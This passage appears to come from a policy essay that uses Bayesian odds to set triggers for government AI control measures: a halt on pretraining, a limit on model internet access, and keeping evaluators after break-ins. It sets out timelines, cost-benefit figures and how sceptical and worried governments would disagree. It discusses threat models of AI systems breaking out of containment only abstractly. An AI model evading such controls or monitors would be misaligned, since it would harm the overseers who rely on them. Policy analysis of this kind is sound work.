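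Evidence against the danger lowers the probability in the same way. If a new training method is four times as likely to succeed when the danger is not real, its success lowers the probability from 29% to about 9%. The government should then end the halt but keep the limit on internet access. If it had only limited internet access, and improved safeguards halved the odds, the probability would fall from about 5% to 2.5% and the government could lift that limit. Two years without another break-in after the first might cut the odds to a third, leaving a probability of 0.3%, too low to justify keeping the evaluators. The odds would fall this much only if the evaluators would probably have noticed a break-in.

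A public agency, not the companies, decides whether each trigger has been met. It has 14 days to rule on internet access and 60 days to rule on the halt, which requires talks with other governments. If the network tests are inconclusive, the limit on internet access applies for 30 days while the agency repeats them. Inconclusive evidence never starts the halt, because a mistaken halt would cost ten times as much as a mistaken limit on internet access. The halt ends after six months unless the agency finds that its trigger is still met.

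The government should decide what the halt covers before it signs anything. If companies had to stop pretraining but could continue their other research, the halt might prevent 5% of the loss instead of 50%. It would then save at most $15 billion and cost $30 billion, so no evidence of danger could justify it.

An if-then commitment also does not remove every disagreement about evidence. Suppose a sceptical government starts at 0.1% instead of 1% but interprets the later evidence the same way. After the repeated attacks it would reach only about 4%, enough to accept the limit on internet access but not the halt. To reach 20%, it would need evidence about 250 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, compared with about 25 times for the more worried government. The two could still agree on a trigger for the halt, but it would have to require evidence roughly ten times as strong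 as the worried government needs, and evidence that strong may come too late.
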